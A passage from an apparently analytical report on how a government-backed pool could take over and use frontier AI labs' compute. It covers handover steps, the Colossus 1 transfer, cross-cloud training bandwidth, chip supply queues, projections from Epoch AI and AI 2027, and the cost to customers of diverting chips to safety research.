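| Party | What the body would need from it |
|---|---|
| United States | Export licences for chips, parts and software; permission for the labs to share protected technology; a promise not to put its own priority orders first |
| Host state | A legal right to enter and run the site, a reliable power supply, and protection from local seizure or conflicting orders |
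| Foreign owner and its lenders | A lease or operating agreement, consent to the new user, and a guarantee of payment |

A treaty could set the governments' obligations, but it wouldn't automatically change a private lease or release a lab from its minimum payments. Each country might have to pass its own law to do that. The body could lose its site the same day if the host state withdrew. If the United States withdrew, the body could still have the chips and buildings, but it would gradually lose access to American replacements and updates.

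## What a pool could physically use, and how soon

Consent or a government order would give a pool the right to use the labs' compute. Engineers at the labs, cloud companies and chip vendors would then have to get the pool's jobs running on it. That could take a few weeks for a cluster that already works, and years for capacity that exists only in a contract.

### The steps of a handover

The pool's operator would first need an inventory of every site that lists the makes of chip, the network, the companies that run the building, and how much capacity the lab can reassign. OpenAI and Anthropic could draw up most of this list from their own records. Google and Meta would first have to decide which of their chips belong to their AI labs.

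Next, the labs would have to free the machines. Training jobs are fairly easy to stop because they regularly save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, so engineers lose only the work done since the last one. Serving customers is harder to stop because the lab has to send their requests to other chips, make them wait or turn them away.

The provider would then delete the old user's data and issue new accounts and keys, and the operator would install its software and copy in its models. A trillion-parameter model takes up about 2 terabytes at 16-bit precision, which a 100-gigabit-per-second link can carry in under three minutes. But adapting the software to an unfamiliar make of chip could take months.

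The site's technicians would have to stay. Meta's Llama 3 cluster had almost eight unexpected interruptions a day, so a large cluster would soon lose capacity without people who know how to maintain it. The operator would also have to keep paying the landlord, the utility and the chip vendor for power, cooling and spare parts.

### How Colossus 1 changed users

SpaceX's Colossus 1 in Memphis is the best real example of a large cluster passing from one frontier lab to another. On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced it would use the whole site and have access to over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs "within the month", according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic buys all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center capacity*. Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, expected to start running Claude there "in the next few days", Techopedia reports. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* assumes Anthropic was using the site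 by 1 June.

The handover therefore seems to have taken less than four weeks. That estimate relies on Anthropic's announcement, because neither company has published the date the last machine changed hands. By comparison, xAI took more than four months to build the first 100,000 H100-equivalents at the site, which was unusually fast.

Anthropic moved its software, models and some customer requests to Memphis. The hardware stayed where it was, and SpaceXAI still owns the chips. Epoch AI saw no major changes in satellite images between February and mid-June, apart from some new solar panels.

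A pool would often face harder conditions than SpaceX and Anthropic did. SpaceX had somewhere else to do its own work. Musk said the next version of Grok was training at Colossus 2, according to The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure*. Anthropic already had software for Nvidia chips and used the site mainly to answer customers' requests, which requires much less communication between chips than training does.

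SpaceX may have been glad to rent out Colossus 1. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble with delays when it tried to link the site to two campuses more than 10 miles away. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* blames the mixture of Nvidia chips, because the newer chips must wait for the older ones in a synchronised training run. But the outlet's claim that the site couldn't train Grok is overstated, since in February 2025, before the newest chips arrived, xAI reported running jobs there on more than 150,000 GPUs.

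The rest of the deal has taken longer. On 20 May, Brown announced that Anthropic would also start using GB200 chips at Colossus 2 during June, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic doesn't expect the last of the contracted capacity until December, seven months after the first announcement. If SpaceX later wanted the chips back, the 90-day notice period would probably delay it longer than the engineering work would.

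### Why installed chips would mostly stay where they are

Moving chips to a central site would waste a lot of time. A rack of 72 GB200 chips weighs well over a tonne, draws about 120 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. A pool could move such racks only to a hall with enough spare power and cooling, and it would usually be better to fill that hall with new chips and leave the old ones running.

Even new chips take time to install in a finished building. According to Epoch AI, CoreWeave said in May 2025 that this took about three months, and later that year that it took weeks. Moving used racks would also involve dismantling, transport and repairs, and the chips would be unusable in the meantime.

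Google's and Amazon's chips are even more closely tied to the systems around them. Google connects up to 9,216 of its TPUv7 chips into one group, called a pod, using its own links and optical switches. Amazon joins Trainium2 chips into groups of up to 64 and connects those groups through its own network. Both companies also develop the software that turns a lab's code into instructions for their chips. A pool that took only the chips, without these networks and software, would lose much of their usefulness.

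The pool would therefore need Amazon to keep operating the Indiana campus, and Google to keep operating the TPUs in its own data centres. If Anthropic's engineers joined the pool, they could keep using both companies' chips from the first day. OpenAI, which has relied mainly on Nvidia chips, would probably have to adapt much of its code.

### Linking sites and clouds

Once the operator controlled several sites, it could give each one separate jobs or try to train a single model across them. Companies have trained single models across several sites, mostly over networks that one company controls.

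| Case | Distance | Connection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini Ultra, 2023 | Several data centres; distances not published | Google's own network | Google trained one model in step across the sites |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.5, 2025 | Several data centres; distances not published | Not published | OpenAI trained one model across the sites |
| Microsoft's Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, 2025 | About 700 miles | Microsoft's own fibre; bandwidth not published | Microsoft designed them to work as one system |
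| Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, 2024 | Three continents | The internet | Up to 14 machines trained a small model |
| SpaceX's Memphis-area campuses, 2026 | More than 10 miles | Not published | SpaceX had trouble with delays |

Distance alone can't explain SpaceX's problem, because a signal crosses 10 miles of fibre in less than a tenth of a millisecond. Constantin also mentions ageing network equipment, which seems a more likely cause.

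A pool would have to link data centres that belong to competing cloud companies. Google has sold private links to other companies' clouds since 2023, in circuits of 10 or 100 gigabits per second. Each H100 chip in Meta's Llama 3 cluster had a connection of 400 gigabits per second, four times the capacity of one of Google's larger circuits.

If the pool trained a model the size of Llama 3 405B on two clouds at once, each cloud would have to send the other an adjustment for each of the model's 405 billion parameters after every training step. At two bytes each, that is 810 gigabytes, which would take 65 seconds over a 100-gigabit circuit. A step on Meta's cluster took about 6 seconds, so the clouds would need at least 11 circuits to keep up, even if they sent the data while the chips worked on the next step.

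The pool could instead exchange data less often, as Prime Intellect did with INTELLECT-1. Its machines synchronised once every 100 steps, and the chips spent 83 to 96% of the time computing. But INTELLECT-1 had 10 billion parameters and ran on at most 112 GPUs, compared with 405 billion parameters and 16,000 GPUs for Meta's model. The method may work at a much larger scale, but no leading lab has publicly reported using it to train a flagship model across rival clouds.

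Mixing chips from different makers would add another problem, because they differ in speed, software and how they round numbers. Adding up the labs' H100-equivalents therefore overstates the largest model a pool could train.

The operator would get more out of the chips by giving each site whole jobs. It could run the largest training job on one big Nvidia campus such as Abilene, serve customers on Trainium, and run thousands of smaller experiments elsewhere. The jobs would exchange data between sites only occasionally, so ordinary links between clouds would be enough.

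### Capacity running now and capacity on order

The table gives rough estimates of when a pool could start using different kinds of capacity, assuming the companies cooperate.

| Kind of capacity | Example | Likely wait |
|---|---|---|
| Running Nvidia cluster | Colossus 1 | A few weeks |
| Running cluster that depends on the chip's maker | Amazon's Trainium2 campus in Indiana | Weeks for Anthropic's jobs; perhaps months for another lab's |
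| Building close to completion | Third building at Lake Mariner, expected in March 2027 | Until it opens, then weeks to three months to install any chips that aren't already there |
| Contract for a site or chips that don't exist yet | OpenAI's Ohio campus; Anthropic's TPUs for 2028 to 2031 | A year or more |

Much of the money in Anthropic's contracts falls into the last group. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the company's amended S-1 lists $213.8 billion of commitments that depend on another company's financing, facilities or approvals, or that carry termination rights. Anthropic expects only $4.3 billion of that, or 2%, to fall due by the end of September 2027. A pool that took over those contracts now would get almost no computing power from them for a year.

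Some suppliers can deliver sooner than others. Muppidi and Huang report that neoclouds and former cryptocurrency miners already have land and power, while Amazon and Microsoft have a backlog of demand. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger projects have longer lead times, so a pool that needs capacity quickly would do better to ask for many medium-sized sites than for one enormous campus.

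### Who gets the next chips

A pool that controlled only today's chips would soon fall behind. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 and expected similar growth in 2026. At that rate, two-thirds of the compute that will exist a year from now hasn't been delivered yet. If OpenAI and Anthropic pooled everything they used at the end of 2025 and added nothing, their share of the world's running compute would drop from 18–24% to 6–8% within a year.

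Chip vendors would therefore have a lot of influence over the pool, since they decide which customers to supply first when demand exceeds production. IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource* put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 80 to 95% in 2025. The top of that range now looks too high, because Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium2 chips made up more than a fifth of all AI computing power sold by the end of 2025. But all three companies depend on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which IAPS estimates makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, so they can't quickly increase supply for a new customer.

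Vendors also promise chips long before they make them. In March 2026, according to FutureSearch, Nvidia agreed to a partnership with Thinking Machines Lab, a much smaller developer, for at least a gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems from early 2027. If that figure is IT power, those systems would have more computing power than Anthropic's whole fleet had at the end of 2025. A pool could ask Nvidia for those chips instead, but without a government order protecting it, Nvidia would have to break or renegotiate its agreement.

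CNBC reported in June 2024 that Elon Musk had told Nvidia to send the social network X 12,000 H100s meant for Tesla, and to give Tesla some of X's later deliveries in exchange. Musk replied that Tesla had had nowhere to turn the chips on. The swap was simple because he ran both companies and X was ready for the chips. Chips redirected to a pool would usually come from a cloud company with its own customers waiting for them.

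The new destination must also have power. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that a shortage of ready buildings had left him with chips he couldn't plug in. If the government put a pool first in Nvidia's queue but gave it no finished data halls, the pool would have the same problem.

### How large a pool could become

Two well-known projections assume far more consolidation than a merger of the labs' present fleets.

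| Pool | Size in H100-equivalents | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 2.9 million | End of 2025 |
| All five leading labs | 6.1 million | End of 2025 |
| Epoch AI's national project | 27 million | End of 2027 |
| Slowdown ending of *AI 2027* | About 50 million | Late 2027 |

The national project comes from *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho 2025, Epoch AI). In this scenario, the US government consolidates private compute and spends about the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. Apollo's peak share would be about $244 billion a year today. Berg and Ho add about $230 billion of new hardware a year to an existing American stock worth $99 billion, which gives 27 million H100-equivalents.

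Running all of those chips for 100 days at 40% of their rated speed would provide about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, roughly 10,000 times as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-4. By the same formula, the chips OpenAI and Anthropic used at the end of 2025 would provide about 2 × 10²⁸, but only if both labs stopped all other work and every make of chip could work on the same model.

Berg and Ho's chip count now looks too low. Threefold growth in 2026 would bring the total sold worldwide to about 60 million H100-equivalents. Five American companies own over 70% of the world's compute, so they alone could pass 27 million about a year earlier than Berg and Ho projected. But a pool of that size would need most of their chips, including those used to select advertisements or serve unrelated cloud customers.

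Their power estimate is probably too low as well. They calculate that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, or about 3,600 H100-equivalents per megawatt. OpenAI's planned campus in Milam County, Texas, would provide about 2,900 per megawatt, and GB200s provide about 1,200. At those rates, the pool would need between 9 and 23 gigawatts of IT power. Much of the gap seems to arise because they assume 40% utilisation. A chip that does useful calculations at 40% of its rated speed can still draw much more than 40% of its peak power, and the site must be able to supply the peak.

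They also estimate that consolidation alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute. But by the December 2025 figures, all five labs together had only 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI, and a merger with Anthropic would have given OpenAI only 1.7 times its own compute. To reach four or five times, a pool would also need compute from other companies or from other parts of Google and Meta.

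Berg and Ho acknowledge that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, that heavy buying could raise prices, and that a much larger training run would need a series of slower tests first. Even after gathering the chips, a pool could spend months learning to use them together.

*AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues published in April 2025. In its slowdown ending, the US president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the advanced projects of five American companies that trail a fictional lab called OpenBrain. Most of their compute is sold to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%.

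AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects a world total of 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027, with 15 to 20% at each leading company. It assumes that the total grows 2.25-fold a year and the leader's share 1.5-fold. These rates imply a total of about 20 million at the end of 2025, which matches Epoch AI's count of chips sold. They also imply that the leader's share was then 7 to 9%, and OpenAI's 1.74 million was just under 9% of the chips sold. The forecast has held up well so far, and growth in 2025 was faster than it assumed.

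The five real labs together had at least 38% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025, so a 50% share for a pool of leading labs is plausible. The sale is less realistic, because OpenAI and Anthropic have almost no chips to sell, so their cloud companies and lessors would have to take part. Google could sell time on its TPUs, but it would have to run most of them for the buyer.

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, an older and more cautious estimate, assumes that a single company could obtain only 10 to 40% of the available supply for a training run across several sites. A pool of OpenAI and Anthropic falls within that range, and a pool of all five labs would be at or above the top of it. The range assumes a competitive market, so a pool formed by government order could exceed it.

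### What a pool gains and who loses service

In 2025, for example, OpenAI used about half of its 1.74 million H100-equivalents for research and development and the other half to serve customers. Taking over only the research half would give the pool about 870,000 H100-equivalents, and no customer would notice at first.

If the operator also moved half of the customer-serving chips, about 435,000 H100-equivalents, to safety research for 100 days, research capacity would grow by half, to 1.3 million. At 40% of their rated speed, the extra chips would provide about 3 × 10²⁷ operations, roughly 140 times the number used to train GPT-4. OpenAI would have to serve around a billion users with half as many chips.

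OpenAI would probably cut free users first, since they bring in the least revenue, and then lower the limits for subscribers and developers. It could soften the loss by switching people to smaller models or delaying less urgent requests.

For a sense of scale, Anthropic gained 276,000 H100-equivalents from Colossus 1 in May, when Claude's users often ran into limits. Anthropic doubled the five-hour limits for its coding tool, Claude Code, on paid plans and stopped reducing limits at busy times for individual subscribers. It also raised the Opus input limit for its lowest tier of developers from 30,000 to 500,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per minute, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic taps SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center for 220,000 GPUs*. The OpenAI customers in this example would lose more than one and a half times as much capacity, though the loss would be spread over far more people.

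Some businesses could switch to the copies of OpenAI's models that Microsoft runs on its own chips, but Microsoft would need spare capacity to take on many of these businesses.
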